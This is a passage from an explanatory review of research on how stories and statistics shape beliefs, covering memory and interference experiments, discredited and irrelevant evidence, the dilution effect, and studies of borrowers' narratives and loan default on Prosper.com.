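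About 1,500 people recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, completed the first part in September 2022, and 1,035 came back the next day. All of them knew from the start that the information would matter for the second payment. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who admitted writing the information down and anyone whose belief moved in the wrong direction after seeing a statistic, which left 984 participants.

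Here, the effect is how far each belief stood from 50% in the direction the evidence supported. Immediately after reading, a statistic had moved beliefs by 20.6 percentage points on average and a story by 18.3. A day later, the statistic's effect had fallen by 73%, to 5.6 points, and the story's by about a third, to 12.3 points.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose a committee begins at 50%, a statistic raises its estimate by 20 points and a story lowers it by 12. If the effects simply add, the estimate is 58% after reading. If they then fade at the rates found in the experiment, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 8 of the story's remain a day later. The estimate is then 47%, so the majority could change sides overnight without anyone learning anything new. The experiment did not test this exact situation, because no participant received both a story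 and a statistic about the same product.

### Why people lose the statistic first

Most individuals either remembered the evidence or forgot it, although the averages suggest that beliefs drift gradually back towards 50%. On the second day, Graeber and colleagues asked participants to write down whatever they could remember about each product. They counted an answer as correct if it gave both the type of information and its direction. By that standard, 61% remembered the story and 27% the statistic.

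Readers who remembered correctly had beliefs almost as far from 50% as the day before, whether they had read a story or a statistic, while the others had returned to roughly 50%. Forgetting therefore accounts for most of the fading. When the average effect of a statistic falls from 20 points to 5, about a quarter of readers still hold roughly the belief they formed on reading it, and the rest have returned to about 50%.

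Remembering the direction was usually enough. Only 7% of participants could reproduce the statistic exactly, and under 2% mentioned their own estimate from the day before.

To explain why stories survive better, Graeber and colleagues adapt a model in which memories compete. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Representativeness*, had used similar ideas to explain errors in judging probabilities. A question such as "how likely is a positive review of this restaurant?" acts as a cue, and the cue brings memories to mind. The right memory is more likely to surface if few others resemble it. Competition from similar but irrelevant memories is called interference. In the basic model, the chance of retrieving the right memory is

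$$r=\frac{1}{\sum_{e}S(e,\,e_c)}$$

where *e_c* is the right memory, *S* measures how similar another memory *e* is to it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all memories, including the right one, which has a similarity of 1 to itself. Someone who retrieves the wrong memory discards it and falls back on 50%. (The model also allows people to recall the exact figures some of the time, whatever the competition.)

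As an invented example, suppose a statistic has a similarity of 0.5 to the memory of each of the other products, because review counts resemble one another, while a story about stale fish and rude waiters has a similarity of only 0.1. With three products, the chance of retrieving the statistic is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, and the chance of retrieving the story is 1/1.2, or 83%. With six products, the chances fall to 29% and 67%. With only one product, there is no competition, so the story has no advantage.

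Graeber and colleagues tested that prediction by giving 1,018 people one, three or six products to judge. Everyone in the three- and six-product groups received one story and one statistic, with no information about the remaining products. The averages below follow from their regression results.

| Products | Story: effect at once / next day | Statistic: effect at once / next day | Correct recall, story / statistic |
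|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 / 12.2 points | 20.8 / 14.5 points | 87% / 54% |
| 3 | 18.5 / 9.4 points | 18.5 / 4.7 points | 75% / 21% |
| 6 | 17.0 / 11.6 points | 21.3 / 2.3 points | 71% / 11% |

With one product, the statistic still had a larger effect than the story a day later. With six products, it had almost no effect, even though participants had no more information to remember than with three. The effect faded because participants had more products to confuse the statistic with. The model does not fit perfectly, since participants remembered the story better than the statistic even with only one product.

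Stories lose their advantage when they resemble one another. In another experiment, 872 people judged a bar, a café and a restaurant, or a close variant of this set-up, each with its own story. A favourable story about the bar moved beliefs by 18.7 points at first and by 4.4 the next day, so it lost about as much of its effect as a statistic had in the main experiment. When all three stories described the interior, only about 1 point remained. The stories about the café and the restaurant were both negative, so anyone who confused them with the bar's story would have changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Similar names also made recall worse. People correctly recalled a restaurant story 64% of the time when the other two products were a bicycle and a video game, but about 40% of the time when they were also restaurants, labelled B and C.

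Imagining details can also increase a number's effect on beliefs a day later. Graeber and colleagues asked some participants to imagine and write down a typical review that would fit the statistic, or the single bare rating, they had just seen. The invented review contained no new information about the product, yet the average effect on beliefs the next day was 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for people who had not imagined one.

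Emotion and attention seem to matter less than one might guess. Participants spent a median of 42 seconds on a story and 32 on a statistic, but this time had little to do with how fast the effect faded. Stories with neutral content were less memorable than stories whose details all pointed the same way, but 49% of participants still recalled them correctly, compared with 27% for statistics.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Graeber and colleagues thought that interference explained nearly all of the difference in fading between stories and statistics, and that it mattered little whether a story fitted the question meant to prompt its recall. When they replaced the story about the bar with one unrelated to bars, recall fell from 47% to 40%, a difference that could have been chance. In the published article, they conclude that a closer fit between story and question does improve recall,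 alongside the effect of interference. The difference in fading was nearly the same in both versions, so it is better established than the explanation for it.

### Persuasion and error

A story in this experiment was good evidence, because the reviewer was drawn at random and participants knew nothing else about the product. The experiment therefore does not support the conclusion that stories distort beliefs and that the distortion grows overnight.

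If every share of positive reviews is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the chance that another review is positive at the number of positive reviews seen plus one, divided by the total number seen plus two. After a single positive review, that chance is 2/3, nearly 17 points above 50%. Graeber and colleagues put the correct average move for a single review slightly higher, at 18.7 points, which makes sense because the review in question might be the one the participant had read about. For the statistics, many of which were close to an even split, the correct average move was 22.0 points.

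By that standard, average beliefs were about right straight after reading. A day later, people who had seen a statistic were about 16 points short of the correct change in belief and people who had read a story were about 6 points short, so both groups had forgotten too much.

The text of the story also seems to have increased its immediate effect on beliefs. In the experiment with imagined reviews, some participants learned only that one randomly selected review was positive or negative, with no description. Their beliefs moved by about 7 points, far less than the 18.7 that a single review justifies. People apparently give one customer's rating more weight when they can read what happened to him. This compares two separate samples, so it is suggestive at best.

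The benchmark is also limited because it counts only the rating and ignores what the words convey. If the fish looked stale, other customers probably ate stale fish too, but nobody can say exactly how many points that should add. Graeber and colleagues therefore avoid drawing conclusions from the size of the immediate effect. Average movement can also look right when some individual beliefs are too high and others too low.

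Outside the laboratory, the stories people hear are not a random sample. Graeber and colleagues suspect that people pass on the most extreme and surprising ones because those are worth telling. If so, because stories are easier to remember than statistics, people would remember unrepresentative cases long after forgetting the statistics that could correct them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not examine which stories people pass on.

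Freling and colleagues measured persuasion, as did the vividness researchers. Their results are even weaker evidence of error, because a persuasive anecdote may also be informative. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett come closer to showing a mistake, because their readers had a reason to discount the case and mostly did not discount it.

### Reading days before a vote

Committee members often receive their papers several days before they meet. If they then vote from memory, these results suggest that the stories in the papers will count for more, relative to the numbers, than they did on first reading. The size of the shift is uncertain because Graeber and colleagues tested only a one-day delay, and their participants were strangers guessing about made-up products.

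A committee can also look at the file again, which participants could not do. The researchers excluded people who took notes because notes remove the problem. The danger is greatest when members rely on the impression they formed at home and nobody reopens the table of figures. Making a careful estimate while reading offers little protection, since few participants mentioned their own estimate from the day before.

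The length of the agenda also matters. A member who has read about one surgical unit may remember its complication rate reasonably well, but if the file covers six, she is more likely to forget the rate or attach it to the wrong unit. She may not remember the accounts much better if every unit comes with one and they all describe a frightening night on a ward.

Board members may remember an account but forget the details they need to weigh it. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* reports that people tend to summarise longer narratives instead of recalling precise details. A board member might remember that a patient was terrified but forget that a campaigner had interviewed thirty other patients to find her. The member would then give the account far more weight than it deserves.

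Graeber and colleagues advise communicators to use statistics when the audience will act soon and stories when there will be a delay, and to attach a fitting anecdote to any statistic they want people to remember. This advice is about persuasion, and an advocate could use it to make a committee's judgement worse. If the aim is an accurate judgement, attaching an anecdote is useful only when it describes a case close to the average. Otherwise, members may remember the exception and forget the statistic.

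## Belief experiments: stories that are discredited or irrelevant

Two experiments from 2026 used material that had no value as evidence, unlike the reviews in the memory experiments. Any change in belief was therefore an error that researchers could measure.

### A recommendation about the wrong company

*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) asked 1,500 people on Prolific to estimate what share of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies positively. Every share was again equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

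Participants then saw one analyst's verdict on each company. For two companies, the verdict was a single sentence saying the analyst thought the company was good or bad. For the other two, the analyst also gave reasons in a short paragraph, such as the leadership team's vision, discipline and calm in difficult times. Half the participants read the verdicts, and the other half watched an AI-generated animated analyst speak the same words.

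Participants knew that each verdict had a 50% chance of being about another company. They made one estimate before learning whether it was and a second afterwards. When the verdict was about another company, the correct second estimate was 50%, however persuasive the analyst had been.

After a verdict on the wrong company, people's second estimates were still 1.3 percentage points from 50% in the verdict's direction if it came without a story, and 4.2 points if it came with one. A verdict on the right company, like a single product review, would have justified a move of about 17 points, so the estimates of people who had seen a story were still about a quarter of that distance from 50%.

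Inattention does not explain the evidence well. To take part, people had to correctly answer a question about what to do with irrelevant information. Musolff and colleagues ran further experiments, each with 750 or 1,000 people, in which they made the notice harder to miss or gave it at a different time.

| Version of the experiment | Error after bare verdict | Error after story |
|---|---|---|
| Original, text | 0.9 points | 3.3 points |
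| Original, video | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Notice on the same screen as the question (video) | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Participants confirm that they have read the notice (video) | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| No estimate before the notice (video) | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Notice before the verdict (video) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral story, text | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The error after stories persisted even when people knew, before seeing the verdict, that it was about another company. They had no earlier conclusion to undo, so the difficulty of undoing one cannot be the main cause.

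As in the memory experiments, participants had little financial reason to be exact. But the payment was the same when the evidence was a bare verdict, and people discarded bare verdicts almost completely.

### Mental simulation

Musolff and colleagues explain the error by mental simulation, meaning that a story leads people to imagine the company. In their model, people do this by recalling companies that resemble the description. The chance that a particular company *d* comes to mind is

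$$p(d)=\frac{S(r,d)}{\sum_{d'}S(r,d')}$$

where *r* is the information they have just received, *S* is similarity, as in the model of forgetting, and the sum runs over all the companies in memory. The company that comes to mind then replaces 50% as the starting point.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone remembers a good company, which 80% of analysts like, and a bad one, which 20% like. A story about a superb leadership team has a similarity of 0.60 to the good company and 0.45 to the bad one. The good company then comes to mind 57% of the time, and the average starting point is 54%. A bare positive verdict has little in common with either company, so its similarity might be 0.50 to the good one and 0.46 to the bad one, which gives a starting point of 51%.

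The person then raises her estimate because of the verdict itself. When she learns that the verdict was about another company, she takes that increase back and returns to 54%, which she thinks was her starting point because she never noticed the earlier shift.

If this is right, a story that is neither flattering nor damning should do little harm, because it would bring good and bad companies to mind about equally. In the neutral version, the analyst still called the company good or bad but then described its offices, its products and how it charged its clients. The difference between the story and the bare verdict fell to 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

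The data do not establish Musolff and colleagues' conclusion that neutral stories remove the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference with neutral stories runs from −0.7 to 2.4 points, and its upper end equals the difference found with the original text stories. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, a gap this large between neutral and evaluative stories would occur by chance about one time in seven even if both had the same effect.

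They also told 1,000 people that the verdict on each company was irrelevant, then asked them to describe the company aloud for at least 20 seconds. A computer model rated the emotional tone of each recording from its sound. Descriptions of companies with positive verdicts sounded more positive than descriptions of companies with negative ones, and the gap was about twice as large after a story as after a bare verdict. People also said they could picture the company more vividly after a story (3.7 on a seven-point scale) than after a bare verdict (3.0).

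The recordings are good evidence that a discredited story leaves an impression, but weaker evidence that the impression causes the error. People who have to talk for 20 seconds about an imaginary company will use whatever they have heard about it.

The same participants were more confident in their estimates after irrelevant stories (41.6 on a scale from 0 to 100) than after irrelevant bare verdicts (37.6). Their confidence also tended to be higher the further their estimates were from 50%, especially after stories. Because 50% was the correct answer, higher confidence tended to go with larger errors. This pattern may come partly from the question, since someone who correctly answers 50% may feel that she is admitting ignorance and so report low confidence.

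In two of the experiments, participants later said whether they had used the irrelevant story. Among those who said they had not, the error after stories was only about 1 point. Musolff and colleagues suggest that the people who admitted using the story felt its influence and could not correct for it. Some of them may instead have chosen to use it because they thought such a detailed account must be informative.

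### Irrelevant clues in a theft case

In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) studied details that don't support any conclusion. They gave 379 participants at the University of Siena one of three versions of the same problem. In one version, one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts in a small town. Participants received ten clues, one at a time, and after each they moved a slider to show how likely they thought each suspect was to be guilty.

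Some clues incriminated one of two named suspects, for example that the suspect had worn gloves on a hot day or had boasted of expensive purchases without having a steady job. Others named neither suspect, for example that one stolen item was an antique necklace or that the mayor had offered a reward. The researchers told participants that each clue had a 45% chance of incriminating the true thief, a 30% chance of incriminating the other suspect and a 25% chance of naming neither.

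These figures fix the correct answer. A clue against suspect A is 45/30, or 1.5, times as likely if A is guilty as if B is. A clue against B has the opposite effect, so clues against the two suspects cancel one for one. Suppose A has three more clues against him than B, and then a clue arrives about the necklace. Starting from even odds, the odds that A is guilty are

$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.30}\right)^3\times\frac{0.25}{0.25}=3.375$$

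or a probability of 77%. The necklace multiplies the odds by one, so it should leave the estimate at 77%.

In the second version, participants had to work out which of two urns somebody was drawing balls from. One urn held more balls of one colour and the other more of another, but white balls were equally common in both. The probabilities were the same as in the theft story, and a white ball took the place of an irrelevant clue. The third version kept the theft story but replaced each irrelevant clue with a message that there was no new information.

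| Version | Changed estimate after an irrelevant event | Average error after one | Participants who tended to reset to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft story with irrelevant clues | 76% | 14.2 points | 45% |
| Urns with white balls | 64% | 10.3 points | 31% |
| Theft story with "no new information" | 62% | 5.1 points | 11% |

Here the error is the distance from the participant's own previous estimate, since an irrelevant event should not change it. For the last column, Albertazzi and colleagues compared several updating rules to find the one that best fitted each participant's answers. The column shows how many participants built up evidence sensibly from the relevant clues but tended to go back to 50% when an irrelevant one appeared.

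People adjusted the slider 62% of the time even when told there was no new information, so they probably made many of the adjustments for no particular reason. Comparing the versions is therefore more informative than looking at the raw rates. For somebody at 77%, the regression results imply that an irrelevant clue moved the estimate about 7 percentage points further towards 50% than the "no new information" message did. Most of this difference came from people who moved all the way to 50%, an answer that an irrelevant clue made about 21 percentage points more likely.

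The story explains less of the effect than the paper's title suggests. At 77%, an irrelevant clue moved people only about 2 points further towards 50% than a white ball did. At 95%, the clue moved them about 6 points further than the white ball and 12 points further than the message. Showing people something irrelevant therefore causes much of the shift towards 50%, and a narrative setting adds to it, mainly when they are already fairly sure.

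Albertazzi and colleagues also estimate that people treated about 12% of irrelevant clues in the story as evidence about a suspect. That figure is very uncertain. When they repeated the estimate on resampled data, its main component ranged from under 1% to 44%, even excluding the most extreme tenth of results.

Answering 50% was also the safe choice, because it earned 75 points whichever suspect was guilty. An honest answer of 77% earned about 82 points on average, but only 41 if the other suspect was guilty. A hundred points were worth one euro, so answering 50% earned about 7 cents less on average. Caution may explain some of the resets, but the payments were the same in all three versions, so caution does not explain why there were more resets after irrelevant clues.

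### The dilution effect

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found a similar pattern in 1981 and named it the dilution effect. Their participants predicted a low grade average for a student who studied 3 hours a week and a high one for a student who studied 31. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions were closer to the average.

*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates to test whether having to justify a prediction protects against the effect. Some students expected to explain their judgements in a recorded interview, while others knew that their answers were anonymous. The table shows how far their predictions were from an average grade of 3.0.

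| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 0.58 grade points | 0.32 |
| Expecting to justify the prediction | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Expecting an interview made dilution worse. The students who expected one worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One predicted poor grades for a student who had never dated anybody for more than two months, seeing this as a sign of emotional instability. Another decided that the student had plenty of energy because he occasionally played tennis, and so predicted good grades.

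When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, the accountable students made more extreme predictions than the anonymous students did, so they were not simply afraid of committing themselves. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that accountability made people use more of the information without making them better at telling which of it was useful. A second task, in which students judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave much the same results. But each combination of conditions had only ten students per task, so the exact figures are unreliable.

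These studies have no correct answer to compare the predictions with. If 31 hours of study justifies a prediction only 0.3 above the average, the anonymous students who saw irrelevant facts were about right, and those who saw only the study hours were too extreme. Albertazzi and colleagues solve this problem by fixing the probabilities, but this gives a correct answer only for each separate step. Someone who had overreacted to earlier clues and reached 90% when the evidence justified 77% would still become more accurate if an irrelevant clue pulled her part of the way back.

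### Whether people are right to assume relevance

One defence of people who dilute evidence is that speakers normally have a reason for mentioning things. The philosopher Paul Grice made relevance one of the basic rules of conversation. If a researcher describes a student's plants and then asks about his grades, a listener might reasonably suppose that the plants are relevant.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested this defence with information about a product. Irrelevant details weakened the effect of relevant ones on people's judgements, but not when participants had reason to doubt that everything they read was relevant. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found little, if any, support for the conversational explanation. Igou defended it in *Additional thoughts on conversational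 and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), and Kemmelmeier rejected his objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007).

Participants in the urn version all knew that white balls were equally common in both urns, and the balls were drawn at random, not chosen by someone to tell them something. Yet 31% of them tended to go back to 50% after a white ball. Conversational habits may explain part of the dilution effect, particularly in the older studies, but they cannot easily explain this result.

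Another possibility is that the details were relevant after all. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that such details change how well a person fits a category. A student who studies 31 hours a week and plays tennis may seem less like a typical hard worker than one who only studies. They found that details that fit the type can remove dilution or even reverse it. This explanation does not work for the theft story, because its irrelevant clues were not about either suspect.

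People may also misjudge the irrelevant item and then combine the evidence properly, as *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* argues from experiments with simple perceptual stimuli. Some clues in the theft story are easy to misread. One mentions a suspicious van near a crime scene, which could suggest that a third person was involved. Someone who then doubts that either suspect did it might well put the slider in the middle. The instructions ruled out a third person, but a real detective would have no such instructions. Albertazzi and colleagues leave the cause open.

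### Two different errors

A discredited story shifts people's beliefs in the direction of the story, whatever they believed before. An irrelevant detail makes people less certain of what they already believed, so the direction of the error depends on their prior belief.

Suppose a hospital board thinks a surgical unit is 77% likely to be unsafe. It then learns that a patient's alarming account was about another hospital. If the board makes the error that Musolff and colleagues found, its estimate will rise somewhat above 77%. If it reads several irrelevant pages about the unit's history and new furniture, its estimate may fall below 77%. If the board started at 23%, the discredited account and the irrelevant pages could each raise its estimate.

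This also explains how neutral stories can seem harmless in one experiment and harmful in the other. The people judging companies started at 50%, with no earlier evidence for a neutral story to weaken. A neutral story might well have done harm if they had first seen good evidence about the company.

Discredited stories made people more confident, but the students in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment were less confident when the extra facts were irrelevant or contradictory than when all the evidence agreed. A board that worries about errors only when its members feel unsure could therefore miss the influence of a discredited story.

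### Effect sizes and expert committees

The average effect of a discredited story is small. A 4-point error matters only when a decision is already close, and the bare verdict caused about 1 of those points. But the story in this experiment was a generic paragraph about an imaginary company, and a real patient's account might leave a stronger impression.

Resets can add up when evidence arrives gradually. Albertazzi and colleagues simulated decision-makers who update correctly on every relevant clue but sometimes return to 50% after an irrelevant event, as often as their participants did. Those who acted once they were 80% sure needed a median of 18 clues when they saw the irrelevant ones and 16 when they saw the "no new information" message instead. The medians were 41 and 29 at 90%, and 78 and 45 at 95%. With white balls instead of a story, the median at 90% was 37, which means that much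 of the delay does not depend on the story either.

Expert committees differ from these participants in ways that could make the errors larger or smaller. Their members know the subject, discuss it with one another and have more at stake than a few cents. They may recognise padding that a student would puzzle over. But they often have to explain their decisions, and Tetlock and Boettger's results suggest this could encourage them to find meaning in the padding.

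Committees also rarely know that a piece of evidence is worthless. A patient may withdraw a complaint because it was false, or because she is tired of the process. In the second case, her account is still evidence, and a committee would be wrong to ignore it completely. The experiments measure how people treat an account they have every reason to ignore, so they don't show how much weight a committee should give one that is merely in doubt.

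Both groups draw practical conclusions that go beyond what they tested. Albertazzi and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant material from files, because telling people it was irrelevant did not stop them from reacting to it. This makes sense if somebody can reliably identify such material, but whoever removes it might also remove a broken-leg cue. Musolff and colleagues suggest answering a false story with another story, since a statistic may not change what people imagine. They did not test this, and the second story could introduce a new error.

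## Online loans: borrowers' stories beside credit data

Prosper.com is an American website where people borrow money from strangers. From 2006 to 2008, borrowers posted requests for three-year loans of up to $25,000, and lenders bid against one another to fund them. Each request combined the borrower's story with financial data. Because researchers later learned who had repaid, they could check lenders' use of real stories against an actual outcome, which was not possible in the belief experiments.

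### How lenders set the interest rate

Borrowers could write anything they liked in a text box. Most explained why they needed the money and why they would pay it back, and some added photographs. Nobody verified these stories. Lenders also saw figures from a credit check, such as missed payments, existing debts and recent applications for credit, along with the borrower's income and employment. Prosper gave each borrower one of seven credit grades, from AA down to HR ("high risk"), but did not reveal the exact credit score behind it.

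The borrower named the highest interest rate he would pay. Each lender then offered part of the money and named the lowest rate she would accept. Suppose a borrower wanted $1,000 and received three offers of $500, at 10%, 12% and 15%. The two offers with the lowest rates won, and the borrower paid 12% on the whole loan.

Lenders demanded higher interest rates from borrowers who looked risky, so the final rate reflects their collective holistic judgement after seeing both the story and the figures. It is a slightly imperfect measure of perceived risk, because some lenders may have accepted a low rate out of sympathy.

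### Lenders against the credit score

*Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016) examined 17,212 loans made between February 2007 and October 2008. About 31% defaulted, from 15% in grade AA to 52% in grade HR. The researchers also had each borrower's exact credit score, so they could compare it with the lenders' judgement.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5.

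| Predictor of default | Area under the curve | Distance above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact credit score | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Interest rate set by lenders | 0.682 | 0.182 |
| Statistical model with all standard financial data | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| The same model with other coded data from the listing | 0.714 | 0.214 |

Iyer and colleagues report that lenders predicted default 45% more accurately than the credit score, and reached 87% of the predictive power of a model using standard financial data. In pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the defaulter had the higher interest rate in about 68 pairs out of 100 and the worse credit score in about 63. Guessing would be right in 50. The percentages compare the margins over guessing, which were 0.182 for the interest rate, 0.125 for the credit score and 0.210 for the model. The interest rate's gain of 0.057 over the credit score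 is large for the credit industry, where an improvement of 0.01 is noteworthy.

But the stories may not have produced the gain. Lenders saw income and employment, which the credit score leaves out, and they could weigh the other figures differently than the score does. The statistical model beat the lenders without any stories, so careful use of the figures alone could explain the lenders' entire lead over the credit score.

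The model also had advantages. It included the exact credit score, and the researchers set its weights using the repayment records of half the loans, then tested it on the other half. Lenders had no such records when they bid. When Iyer and colleagues instead set the weights on earlier loans and tested the model on later ones, lenders reached 93% of its predictive power.

Another worry is that high interest rates might cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, which would make lenders look better at prediction than they were. Iyer and colleagues checked this by comparing borrowers just above and just below the borders between credit grades. These borrowers are almost equally creditworthy, but those just below a border pay noticeably higher rates. They did not default noticeably more often. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but it does rule out high rates as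 the cause of the whole pattern.

### What lenders learned from the stories

To isolate the stories, Iyer and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each loan's interest rate from everything they could put into numbers. That included the financial data and crude facts about the listing, such as the length of the text, the share of misspelled words and whether there was a picture. The difference between the actual and predicted rates is the part of the lenders' judgement that the coded data cannot explain. If that difference predicts default, lenders must have learned something from the content of the text or pictures, or from another uncoded part of the listing.

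The leftover predicted default, but only weakly. Its area under the curve was 0.538 among borrowers in the four lowest grades and similar among better borrowers. The part of the interest rate that came only from standard financial data had an area of 0.573 among borrowers in the lowest grades and 0.591 among better borrowers.

These results allow a rough estimate of *C*, the term in the lens equation for useful information a judge draws from outside the listed cues. The leftover from the regression on financial data explained about 0.4% of the variation in default, which implies a *C* of roughly 0.06, slightly above the usual figure of about zero. This estimate may overstate the stories' contribution, because a regression that fits the financial data imperfectly leaves some of the data's influence in the leftover.

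Another test used borrowers' exact credit scores, which were hidden from lenders. Lenders saw only the grade each score fell into, yet within a typical grade they charged borrowers with the highest scores about 1.4 percentage points less interest than those with the lowest. Iyer and colleagues calculate that lenders had inferred about a third of the hidden difference in creditworthiness, mostly from the financial figures. The uncoded content contributed detectably only in the four lowest grades, where it accounted for 39% of what lenders inferred. This test is bound to favour the figures, because a credit score itself summarises financial history.

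The most useful piece of nonstandard information was the maximum interest rate the borrower had named. Naming a low maximum raises the risk of getting no loan, which matters less to a borrower with good alternatives than to one whom every bank has refused. A low maximum is therefore a more believable sign of creditworthiness than a statement such as "I always pay my bills", which either borrower can write without risk.

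### Claims that brought in money

Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, studied the stories directly. They sampled 1,493 funded and unfunded loan requests from June 2006 and June 2007, with about equal numbers from each credit grade. Pairs of research assistants read every story and recorded which of six "identity claims", or descriptions of what kind of person the borrower was, it contained. The average story made about 1.5 of these claims.

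Borrowers with worse credit grades made more claims. With credit grade, loan terms and borrowers' disclosures about themselves held constant, each extra claim was associated with roughly 12% more money offered. This was small compared with the effect of credit grade. On the study's logarithmic scale, one extra claim corresponded to an increase of 0.11, while a grade of AA instead of HR corresponded to an increase of 4.23.

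Lenders had funded 728 of these loans, and two years later the borrowers who made more claims had done worse.

| Claims in the story | Loans | In default after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12.2% |
| One | 261 | 18.4% |
| Two | 215 | 24.2% |
| Three | 110 | 26.4% |
| Four or more | 52 | 28.8% |

The table makes the relation between claims and default look stronger than it is, because weaker borrowers made more claims and would have defaulted more often anyway. Herzenstein and colleagues still found a relation after adjusting for credit grade and the other data, but the differences they report narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The top and bottom rows also include only 11 and 15 defaults.

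What borrowers claimed mattered more to lenders than how many claims they made.

| Claim | Share of stories | Lenders' response | Later repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 62% | More money, lower rate | More likely to repay early than on schedule |
| Hardworking | 26% | No clear effect | No clear relation |
| In economic hardship | 25% | No clear effect | Worse |
| Successful | 20% | More money, lower rate | No clear relation |
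| Moral | 15% | No clear effect | Better |
| Religious | 6% | Perhaps slightly less money | No clear relation |

Lenders rewarded claims of success, which had no clear relation to repayment. They did not react to claims of hardship, although borrowers who made them had about two and a half times the odds of defaulting rather than repaying early. In terms of Bayes' rule, lenders gave weight to a claim whose likelihood ratio may have been close to one and ignored a claim whose ratio was well above one. The sample of 728 loans could have been too small to reveal a modest relation between claims of success and repayment.

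### Mining the text for signs of default

A computer can process far more stories than ten research assistants can read, and it can use repayment records to find which words help predict whether a borrower will repay. Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, used this method, called text mining, on Prosper loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008. Of about 122,000 requests, lenders had funded 19,446, and roughly a third of those loans ended in default.

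The researchers counted 1,052 common words and two-word phrases, and added measures such as spelling mistakes and text length. They trained five statistical models on nine tenths of the loans, combined the models' predictions, and tested the result on the remaining tenth. They repeated this with each tenth in turn until they had tested every loan.

| Borrowers | Financial and demographic data | With the text added |
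|---|---|---|
| Grades AA and A | 0.774 | 0.789 |
| Grades B, C and D | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| Grades E and HR | 0.626 | 0.656 |
| All | 0.707 | 0.726 |

These figures are also areas under the curve. Netzer and colleagues report an overall gain of 2.64%, but the gain is about 9% if scores are measured from the level of guessing, as Iyer and colleagues measured theirs. The combined model would rank about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. The text alone scored 0.667, nearly as high as all the financial and demographic data together.

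A small gain in ranking can still raise returns. Netzer and colleagues calculated the return from investing $1,000 in each of the 1,000 loans that looked most profitable. Using the text to help choose the loans would have earned $57,571 more on the $1 million invested. They assumed that defaulters first repay a quarter of the loan, and they included only loans that lenders had funded.

Netzer and colleagues illustrate the differences in wording with two invented borrowers who each want $2,000 to fix a roof. One writes that he is hard-working, has been married for 25 years and has two wonderful boys, asks for help, blesses the reader and promises to repay. The other writes that the past year in a new home has been great, that the roof now leaks, and that he pays his car loan and other bills on time. Their model predicts that the first borrower is about eight times as likely to default as the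 second.

Borrowers who defaulted were more likely to write about hardship ("payday loan", "divorce"), plead ("please help"), and mention God and their families. Those who repaid wrote more about their finances ("after tax", "minimum payment"), events such as a graduation, and the longer term.

The researchers report something close to a likelihood ratio for individual words. "God" was 2.0 times as common in the requests of defaulters as in those of people who repaid, and "reinvest" was 4.8 times as common among people who repaid. If a third of borrowers default, the odds of default are 1 to 2. Seeing "god" in a request then raises the chance of default to about 50%, and seeing "reinvest" lowers it to about 9%. These figures are approximate because the ratios compare how often words occur, not how many requests contain them. A lender also cannot multiply the ratios for "god" and "god bless",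 since the two nearly always occur together.

Netzer and colleagues also conclude that defaulters write like liars and extroverts. This conclusion is much less secure than the prediction itself. They compared the requests with 64 lists of words, found that 14 were related to repayment, and interpreted those using earlier research on how liars and extroverts write. But a borrower who mentions his children, his divorce and the coming month may just be describing his life. The researchers acknowledge that many defaulters sincerely expected to repay.

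Using such words to refuse loans may also be unfair, because a lender who marks people down for writing "god" may be penalising them for their religion. Netzer and colleagues warn that any such use must comply with fair lending law.

### Informative text, badly weighed

The three Prosper studies can all be right, even though they seem to disagree about whether borrowers' stories help, because a text can contain information that its readers weigh wrongly. Iyer and colleagues found that lenders judged risk well, Herzenstein and colleagues found that stories misled lenders, and Netzer and colleagues found that stories contain valuable information.

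Netzer and colleagues come closest to showing this. Their financial data included the final interest rate, which already reflected how lenders had judged the story. If lenders had used the text perfectly, adding it to the model should not have improved the predictions, but it did. However, the model lacked several figures that were available to lenders, including past missed payments and income. Some words may have been correlated with those figures. If so, part of the gain came from lenders misjudging the figures rather than the stories.

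Lenders were right about many words, though. Netzer and colleagues compared how strongly each word was associated with default and with failure to attract funding, and found a correlation of 0.35. "Need help" was associated with both, so lenders were right to be wary of it. "God bless" and "payday loan" were more closely tied to default than to rejection, so lenders seem to have given them too little weight. Phrases such as "explain why" put lenders off more than the defaults justified.

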